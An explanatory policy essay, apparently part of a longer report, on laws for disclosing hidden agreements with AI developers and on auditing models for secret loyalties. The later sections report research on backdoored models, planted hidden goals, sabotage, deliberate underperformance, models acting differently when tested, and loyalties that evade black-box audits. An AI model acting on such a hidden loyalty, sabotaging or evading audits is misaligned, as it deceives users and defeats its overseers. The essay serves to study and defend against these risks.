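The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but presidents now make most international agreements without asking the Senate. In 1969 a congressional subcommittee began discovering agreements on military aid and bases that Congress had known nothing about. Congress responded in 1972 with the Case-Zablocki Act, which required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of such an agreement within 60 days after it took effect. A separate law required publication within 180 days, with many exceptions.

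In *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020), Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith investigated how well the US State Department discloses these agreements. They requested the memos it sends to Congress with each agreement, and had to sue to get them. They received 5,689 memos, covering 1989 to 2017. In their summary for Just Security, a website on national security law, they report that the department was often late and probably didn't report every agreement. It published only about half of those it did report. In almost a fifth of the memos, the department cited a legal authority that they thought couldn't plausibly justify the agreement.

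They blame disorganisation, outdated rules and a lack of resources, whereas the executive in the Plavix case knew exactly what he was hiding. But the effect on Congress can be similar. In 2020 the United States reportedly signed an agreement with Sudan and a side agreement containing the text of a law for Congress to pass. Sudan could veto changes to that text, and the public couldn't read either agreement.

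#### The 2022 reform

Congress tightened the law in December 2022, and the changes took effect in September 2023. Agencies now have 15 days to send an agreement to the State Department, which reports to Congress every month. The department must report each agreement after it is signed and again after it takes effect, and must explain the agreement's legal basis. It must publish the text within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. The law also covers nonbinding commitments if they could significantly affect foreign policy, or if a leading member of either foreign affairs committee asks about them in writing.

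That last provision gives a single legislator real power. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used it to request the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States. The administration included the text in its report the following month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). Senator Warren had no such power when she asked for the Pentagon's eight AI agreements.

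An early review, Just Security's *Transparency of International Agreements Under the Revised Case-Zablocki Act*, found much more openness after six months. A 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was less favorable. *International Commitments* found that 90 of the 311 agreements and commitments sent to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025 arrived late. One from early November 2024 reached Congress at the end of March. The State Department also missed the publication deadline about half the time, and it spread the material over four web pages that could not be searched together.

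Publication then nearly stopped. By March 2026, the State Department hadn't posted the text of any binding agreement that had taken effect since June 2025, according to *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements* (Anderson, 2026). Anderson works for Lawfare, the publication suing the department, so this is one side's account. But on 31 August a federal judge rejected almost all of the government's motion to dismiss, and wrote that a shortage of resources doesn't excuse missing the deadlines.

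The law sets no fine for a late report. Congress has twice withheld money for unreported agreements, but the restriction ended as soon as the department sent the text. The Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* suggests restricting the money automatically whenever a report is late, unless Congress votes to release it. That would be a much stronger incentive to report on time, because officials would lose access to the money by waiting.

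The Case-Zablocki Act applies to a few agreements about AI, such as a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI that the State Department has reported. It doesn't apply to contracts with American developers or to the White House review framework. The Act might cover a nonbinding deal with a foreign developer, since it includes foreign entities that aren't governments, but it exempts nonbinding deals made under defence or intelligence authority. This exemption is large, since the Pentagon identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements when Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway sued for them.

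### What investors must be told

American securities law requires AI developers that sell shares to the public to file their material contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where anyone can read them. A contract is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies needn't file most contracts made in the ordinary course of business, unless the business depends heavily on them. Once listed, a company generally has four business days to report a new material contract outside its ordinary business. If it misleads investors, both the SEC and the investors can sue.

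Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus came with 33 exhibits (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). In one, the chipmaker Broadcom agrees to accept up to $42 billion in notes, instead of cash, as rent for chips. That agreement took effect on 31 March, almost seven months before the public could read it. The prospectus also revealed that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it needs the capacity, and that Amazon may own at most 12% of the company (Mint, *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*).

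Companies may black out terms that they keep private and that aren't material. Anthropic used this rule to withhold chip prices and the revenue targets that can determine whether it receives up to $30 billion from Google. The targets matter to the Kenyan hospital because if Anthropic had to reach a certain revenue by June to get Google's money, it would have a reason to sell the flaw-finding model in May. Outsiders now know that such pressure may exist, but can't tell how strong it is.

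Disclosure can also come late. Anthropic submitted its first draft S-1 confidentially in June. The table of its contractual obligations was still blank in the public version of 26 October, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). An amendment of 2 November gave the total as $895.4 billion.

A deal can first become public through the other party's filing, as happened with Apotex. *Anthropic's S-1*, from the trading platform Augment's newsletter, reports that SpaceX's filing showed Anthropic was paying xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power. OpenAI hasn't listed, so outsiders must rely on its partners' filings for the same kind of information.

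A listed developer probably wouldn't have to file the bank's contract. If the contract was worth $100 million, it would equal about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, which was $16.3 billion according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Selling access to a model is also ordinary business for an AI company. The filing rule protects investors, who might be happy with the sale.

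### Orders from competition authorities

The FTC can order companies to answer detailed questions about their business even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The agency sets the deadline, and a company that doesn't answer risks a court order and daily fines. In January 2024 it used this power to demand information about AI partnerships from Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

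The staff report of January 2025 covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. According to the report, the cloud companies had rights to a share of the developers' revenue, and some rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions or to have exclusivity. The developers also had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The staff worried that such terms could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers and give the cloud companies sensitive information about it. Anthropic later raised a similar concern in its prospectus, warning that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026)).

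The FTC read the agreements and gave the public a general description that protected commercial secrets. The public learned more from this description than from the companies' announcements, and got it 21 months before Anthropic's prospectus. But the FTC's work was a single study of three partnerships. The FTC could find the bank's contract by asking a developer for all its exclusive agreements, but no rule requires the developer to disclose them unless asked.

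### Requests for government records

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond. If it refuses or doesn't answer, the requester can sue, and a court can order it to release the records and pay legal costs. The law doesn't apply to private companies, so it covers a developer's contracts only when a federal agency has them.

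Agencies may withhold properly classified information, drafts and internal advice, and trade secrets or confidential commercial information that they got from someone else. A 2019 Supreme Court decision made AI contracts easier to redact, because a company no longer has to show that releasing commercial information would seriously harm its competitive position. It may be enough that the company keeps the information private and gave it to the government on the understanding that it would stay private.

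The law has still produced documents, including the Pentagon contracts and the memos that Hathaway and her colleagues studied. But it is slow and works best for people who can afford to sue. Public Citizen, a consumer group, requested the text of agreements on critical minerals that the State Department had promoted in a fact sheet in February 2026. The department didn't process the request in time, so the group had to sue.

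Agencies also publish some information about purchases without being asked. In October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would buy Anthropic's services without inviting other bids. Its notice gave no price, and only after FedScoop asked did the department disclose that the contract would last six months. According to FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*, the legal authority the department cited applies to contracts worth less than $350,000, and larger ones need a formal written justification. An official who wanted to avoid attention would therefore have a reason to keep each contract small.

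### Protection for employees who speak up

The laws above work only if the reporting party is honest or someone contradicts it, and often only employees can contradict it. In June 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but their employers. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024), they also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous hotline, which helps only if the people who run it weren't involved in the deal.

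California's Senate Bill 53 fills part of this gap. Since January 2026 it has protected employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at frontier developers. They may tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Employees can sue if they suffer retaliation. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. The attorney general's first anonymised summary of employees' reports isn't due until 2027.

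These protections would suit a safety engineer who learned that her employer had secretly agreed to skip a test, but not an accountant who noticed the bank's payments. The accountant doesn't work on safety, and the other banks' six-month wait wouldn't cause any deaths. California's general whistleblower law might still protect him if he reasonably believed that the false announcement was illegal.

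The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report violations of federal law, security flaws or serious dangers to the public. Employers couldn't use confidentiality agreements to waive these rights. The accountant would again have to show that a broken promise was also a violation or a danger. Congress could help him by protecting reports about any agreement that contradicts a developer's published commitments. Ezell and Bucknall's options for stopping companies from hiding risks include limiting confidentiality and protecting people who report those risks.

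### What European regulators can demand

The European Commission can demand documents from developers, so developers that offer general-purpose models in the European Union must keep technical records of how they trained and tested the models. The Commission sets the deadline for responding and can fine a developer for refusing or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. Officials must protect trade secrets.

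These duties concern a model's safety and how it works, so the Commission might discover a private promise to shorten a safety test, but it would have little reason to ask which bank gets the model first. Its competition officials have separate powers to demand contracts and search offices, and they could look for exclusive deals if another bank suspected one and complained.

### Graded disclosure for a classified contract

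Several of these laws already show officials more than they show the public, but none of them would deal well with the following contract. An intelligence agency pays a developer $50 million to tell nobody for a year about twelve software flaws that its model has found. The developer has publicly promised to tell software makers about every flaw within 90 days. The contract is a secret side deal, and the Kenyan hospital is one of many organisations relying on the promise. Graded disclosure could work like this:

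1. Both parties report the contract within 15 days to a regulator whose staff have security clearance, and to the intelligence committees of Congress. They describe any unwritten terms and sign a statement that nothing is missing.
2. The regulator compares the contract with the developer's public promises and finds the conflict with the 90-day rule.
3. The parties give a reason for each detail they want to withhold and a date when that reason will end. They have an excellent reason to withhold the list of flaws, a weaker one to withhold the price, and hardly any to hide the fact that the 90-day promise has an exception.
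4. If the regulator and the agency disagree, a judge with security clearance decides. The agency shouldn't have the last word, because it may want to hide its own mistakes.
5. The regulator publishes a short notice. It states that the developer's 90-day promise doesn't cover certain flaws, because of a government agreement that ends within a year.
6. An auditor checks that the parties are doing what they reported and no more.
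7. The regulator publishes the contract when the year is over, unless the judge agrees to an extension.

The hospital would learn from the notice that the promise had a gap, and might keep better backups or watch its network more closely, though the notice wouldn't help it repair any of the twelve flaws. Members of Congress would know what to ask about. A foreign spy would learn fairly little, since the US government has admitted for years that it keeps some flaws secret and has published its procedure for choosing them.

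The audit in the sixth step is the hardest. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that government contracts often forbid companies to keep any data, so a developer may not know how an agency uses its model. The paper proposes that agencies log their use of AI and keep the logs as official records. Without logs, an auditor could check only what the contract permitted. The paper also proposes giving the GAO more capacity to audit AI in national security work and leaving whistleblowers in that field free to talk to Congress.

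### What disclosure costs

The agency could object that every extra reader might leak the contract. In the simple model of leaks, five insiders who each have a 2% chance of talking expose a deal 9.6% of the time. If ten officials and legislators also read the contract, the chance rises to 26% (1 − 0.98¹⁵), which is a serious risk for a list of unrepaired flaws. The regulator could reduce it by having two people read the contract in the agency's secure room, and by leaving out details it doesn't need, such as the names of the flaws. The risk of leaks is a good reason to limit who reads such contracts, but not to exempt thousands of defence agreements without looking at them.

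Disclosure can also weaken a party's position in negotiations. If chipmakers knew what Anthropic paid, each could refuse to charge the next customer less. Publishing the price of the bank's exclusive access could likewise help developers keep prices high. Regulators can avoid most of this by publishing the terms that change a promise and withholding the price. They can also wait to publish until the parties have signed. Hathaway and her colleagues limited their proposals to completed agreements because they didn't want to restrict the government's freedom to negotiate.

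A third objection is that people will stop writing things down. The Plavix case is strong evidence of this, since the executive made his promise orally after the FTC's staff rejected the written one. Governments may have done something similar. The original Case-Zablocki Act covered only binding agreements, and *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, by Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, draws on databases with more than 3,000 nonbinding ones. This doesn't prove that officials were avoiding the law, because nonbinding agreements are also quicker to make and easier to change. The reform brought many nonbinding agreements into the open. In Lawfare, the law professor Duncan Hollis counts 88 among the 311 agreements that the GAO examined, and the State Department reported them more punctually than the binding ones.

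A rule can cover unwritten promises, as the drug law does, but officials still need some way to learn of them. The Case-Zablocki Act requires officials to write down binding oral agreements but has no explicit requirement for nonbinding ones, so a president's spoken assurance might go unrecorded. Asking both parties for a sworn statement helps, because an executive who would leave out a detail may be less willing to commit a crime by lying under oath. Unwritten promises are also riskier to rely on. The bank might pay $100 million for a signed contract but much less for a manager's word, so a disclosure rule could make secret deals less common even if it didn't expose many of them.

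### Which rules would catch the equal-access deal

| Rule | Does it reach AI developers now? | Would it reveal the bank's six months of sole access? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-settlement rule | No | Not as it stands; a version for AI would make both the bank and the developer report it |
| Case-Zablocki Act | Only through some agreements with foreign governments or organisations | No |
| Securities rules | Yes, if they sell shares to the public | Probably not, because the contract is small and part of ordinary business |
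| FTC study | Yes, if the FTC sends an order | Only if the FTC asks about exclusive contracts |
| Freedom of Information Act | Only through records that a federal agency has | No, because both parties are private |
| California's AI whistleblower rule | Yes, for safety staff | Probably not |
| Proposed federal whistleblower law | Not yet | Only if an employee reports it and can show a violation or a danger |
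| EU AI Act | Yes, if they offer models in the EU | Probably not, because the duties concern safety and how models work |
| Graded disclosure, as described above | No | Yes, if the parties report honestly; the other banks would learn within weeks that the promise had an exception |

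## Testing AI models for hidden loyalties

A disclosure rule works only if there is a written agreement to disclose. Suppose a developer's chief executive promises a bank that the developer's model will steer people who ask for financial advice towards the bank's mortgages. Nobody writes the promise down. The developer builds this secret loyalty into the model, and the bank later returns the favour by buying more of the developer's services. A regulator could read every contract the two companies had signed and find nothing wrong. The evidence would be in the model and the records of its training.

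A hidden bias counts as a secret loyalty only if someone caused it on purpose, according to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Some loyalties make a model do one fixed thing in narrow circumstances, such as recommending a particular bank's mortgages to people in one city. A model with a broader loyalty would decide for itself when and how to help the bank. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) thought in *AI Integrity* that existing models couldn't yet scheme for someone in this broader way, but might soon be able to.

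### What auditors can examine

Auditors can start by testing the model's behaviour. They might ask for mortgage advice 10,000 times, posing as different customers, and count how often the model ranks each bank first. This needs no more access than a customer has. It would reveal a frequent bias but miss one that appears only in situations the auditors didn't try. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models are getting better at recognising tests and behaving differently during them, and that standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from models that researchers had trained to misbehave.

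Auditors who have the weights can also study a model's internal workings as it answers. In 2024 Anthropic built a detector for sleeper agents, models trained to write insecure code in response to some questions. The detector used the models' internal activity to distinguish those questions from harmless ones almost perfectly. Anthropic didn't know whether this would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour. Internal evidence can be ambiguous, since activity related to the bank might reflect a bias or just knowledge about banks.

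Training data might contain the examples that taught the model to favour the bank, even if the model rarely shows the bias. But a frontier model learns from trillions of words, and a small number of tainted documents can corrupt it. If one document in 100,000 were tainted, an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a tainted one. Software can check far more documents, but Banerjee and Aarne warn that it will miss some tainted ones and reject many harmless ones.

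The training code shows which answers the developer rewarded and which data it removed. The code might reveal a rule that favours the bank, but not a bias that came from the data. There is also a lot of it to read, and AI writes most of it. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic was adding in November 2026. An auditor would probably need AI, preferably from a different developer, to check that much code.

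Access records show who changed the data, code or weights, and when. If someone who had never worked on financial advice added a large file about mortgages the night before training, auditors would know to examine that file. The records would be much less useful if that person had permission and a plausible reason. They also help only if someone reads them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of its AI agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of those.

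### Searching for planted goals

To measure how well audits work, researchers plant a hidden goal in a model and ask other people to find it. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model they had trained to chase high scores in ways its makers wouldn't want, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the goal.

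Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman explain in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, that the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data. The team that failed could only send questions to the model, which is all that most outside auditors can do. The experiment had only one model and four teams, so it can't show how much of the difference was due to access and how much to skill. But in a later contest by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, access to a model's answers alone was also not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

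A human team can search a given model for a hidden goal only once, because afterwards the team knows the answer. Researchers therefore built AI systems to do the searching, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that these also uncovered a planted goal. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. One person working with an automated auditor correctly identified three models trained to sabotage the company and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. The chance of getting all five right by tossing a coin for each is 1 in 32. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the test doesn't show whether the audit can catch a saboteur that does.

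Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. On each attempt it made ten guesses about the model's behaviour, and the researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right.

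The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation and 58.0% of the time using the best tool, in which a second AI system wrote many varied passages for the model to continue. Tools for reading the model's internal workings did worse than the best questioning tools, which is surprising after the 2025 contest. One reason is that the investigator often misused good evidence. In one case, the model's hidden habit was cheating on programming tests and the internal evidence pointed to programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles. The investigator was a fairly small model, so a more capable one might do better.

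Success also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Averaged over all tools, the investigator found the behaviour 51.3% of the time in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. In the hardest group, the investigator did worse with nine of the twelve extra tools than with conversation alone. A good result on easy models is therefore weak evidence that an audit would catch a developer who tried hard to avoid detection.

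### Models loyal to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of a small, openly available model to have a secret loyalty to one politician. In a narrow set of circumstances, the models encouraged users about 70% of the time to take extreme and harmful action that would benefit the politician. Outside those circumstances, they did so at most once in 40 conversations.

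The researchers then tried to find the loyalty with five questioning techniques, using each 30 times per model at each level of advance knowledge. They never found it when they knew only that the model might be secretly loyal to someone, or when they knew which circumstances triggered the loyalty but not whom it favoured. Once they knew the politician's name, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts.

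An auditor could instead test a list of possible beneficiaries and circumstances. With 200 beneficiaries, 500 circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination, this would take two million conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive even for a moderately long list. But if each conversation cost a dollar, a government might think $2 million a reasonable price for checking a model that its army will use. The search would still fail if the list left out the actual beneficiary or the relevant circumstances.

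Testing would also need ordinary models for comparison. When auditors knew both the politician and the circumstances, they asked such leading questions that models without the loyalty sometimes gave answers that looked loyal. The smallest of these models did so in 70% of these audits.

Training data gave better evidence. Lamerton and Roger mixed the examples that taught the loyalty with ordinary conversations, then had an AI monitor rate 100 random samples by how worrying they looked. When 12.5% of the data was tainted, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were tainted. When about 3% of the data was tainted, one of the three samples with the highest rating was. An auditor who followed up those few samples would have found the problem. But at 12.5%, about 12 of the 100 samples would have been tainted, and the monitor gave only five of them its highest rating. A real developer's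 data might contain a much smaller proportion of tainted examples, and they warn that more sophisticated tampering might escape this kind of check entirely.

### How far planted cases resemble real ones

In some ways, these experiments make the auditors' job easier than it would be in practice. The investigator in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment knew that every model had something to find. The researchers also added each behaviour through a short period of extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops throughout training. Lamerton and Roger used models much smaller than frontier models, and they think a developer with more resources could produce a loyalty that appears more reliably.

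In other ways a real auditor would be better off. Fairly few parties could arrange a secret loyalty at a particular developer, and the first to consider are the company's executives, its largest investors and the government. An auditor who knew that the bank had suddenly doubled its spending with the developer would test mortgage advice early. Employees at a real developer might also reveal the arrangement.

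In the closest known real case, it became public in July 2025 that Grok 4, xAI's model, looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The behavior was easy to see, and xAI said it was unintended. Testing can show that a model defers to someone, but not whether anybody intended it to. To find that out, auditors would need to see the training records and question the people who trained the model.

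### Rules, auditors and records

Auditors need a standard to judge a model against. If the developer has published a rule that its model recommends financial products on their merits, a model that favours one bank's products breaks the rule. Without such a rule, the developer could call the favouritism an ordinary commercial choice. Forethought recommends that the published rules also require models that do AI research to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. Their refusals would partly replace those that human researchers might once have made.

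Forethought also wants several independent groups to test whether models follow these rules, and auditors to examine the training data and code as well as the model. Some developers already share internal evidence with outsiders. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received the unredacted report, a draft of the company's internal review, and written answers to its questions. It also interviewed key employees. Access to the draft review lets an outsider check whether managers toned down the published version. But Anthropic decided what to share, and an auditor checking whether a model is loyal to the chief executive shouldn't have to rely on documents the chief executive selected.

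Executives are also a particular problem for record-keeping because they can often override security controls, claim a business reason for unusual access and influence internal reviews. Banerjee and Aarne, who point this out, recommend requiring several people to approve any change to the training data and any model release, and keeping copies of the data in different places, in storage that nobody can alter. At least one approver should be someone the chief executive can't dismiss, and an outside auditor could hold one of the copies.

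Developers should also regularly check a digital fingerprint of the model they are running, a short code calculated from its weights. The fingerprint would change if someone replaced the approved model with one that favoured the bank, but the check would miss a model that already favoured the bank when the auditors approved it. Fingerprints are much less useful during training, because the weights change constantly. Saving the weights at every step would take an enormous amount of storage, and auditors can't repeat the training to check them because it wouldn't produce exactly the same weights.

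Requiring several approvals doesn't help if people approve whatever an AI system recommends. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. They suggest submitting some deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many the human reviewers reject. If the reviewers missed most of the flawed proposals, the company would have little reason to trust their other approvals.

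### Who audits a government's own model

Governments increasingly use customised versions of commercial models. In the United States, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency can test these models. Both have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign power, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president, who heads their branch of government. Dillingham and colleagues add that the executive branch controls contracts, export licences and competition cases that are very important to developers. A developer might therefore bias its model towards the president without being asked, in the hope of getting the next contract.

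Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team, with a legal right to test the models that government uses and a duty to report to Congress and, where possible, the public. They suggest that, until then, independent researchers test the commercial models, since many officials use them too. These tests are worth doing, but they wouldn't reveal a loyalty that someone added while customising a model for the army. To find one, Congress's team would need security clearance and access to the customised model's weights and training records.

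A congressional majority that supports the president might prefer not to test AI models for hidden loyalties, so senior members of the minority should also be able to order an audit, much as they can already request the text of some nonbinding international agreements.

Buying from several developers is another safeguard, because officials can then use one company's model to check another's work. This helps most when only one company is at fault. If the president pressed every supplier to build in the same loyalty, these checks might miss it, although involving more companies would also mean more people who could expose the plan.

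### How much a clean audit lowers the probability

Even a thorough audit can't prove that a model has no secret loyalty, because auditors can't try every situation or understand every calculation the model makes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) expressed similar uncertainty about a different danger, judging the risk that models would act against human interests on their own to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

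The more often an audit detects real loyalties, the more a clean result lowers the probability that a model has one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is secretly loyal to someone, and the audit never flags a model that has no secret loyalty. If the audit detects a real loyalty 58% of the time, it misses 42%. The chance that the model is secretly loyal and passes is 0.05 × 0.42, or 2.1%, and the chance that it has no secret loyalty and passes is 95%. After a clean audit, the probability of a secret loyalty is therefore 2.1 ÷ 97.1, or about 2.2%.

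| Chance of finding a loyalty that exists | Probability of a loyalty after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 0%, as when Lamerton and Roger didn't know the politician | 5% |
| 22%, the average for Sheshadri and colleagues' hardest models | 3.9% |
| 58%, Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool | 2.2% |
| 58% in each of two independent audits | 0.9% |

The 5% figure is invented, and real audits may do better or worse than these experiments. The last row also depends on the two auditors missing different things. If both asked the same questions, the second audit would add little, so it would be better to have one team study the model's behaviour and another its training data.

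Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment can't show how often audits raise false alarms, because every model in it had a planted behaviour. Suppose 5% of models were secretly loyal, and an audit caught 58% of them but also wrongly flagged 5% of honest models. A flagged model would then have only about a 38% chance of being secretly loyal, so investigators should check the training records before accusing anyone.

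A remaining risk of 2% may be acceptable for a model that compares mortgages, since customers can get a second opinion, but it is far too high for one that controls an army's weapons. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend treating even a model that has passed its audits as possibly compromised, by limiting what it can do without permission and monitoring it while it works.
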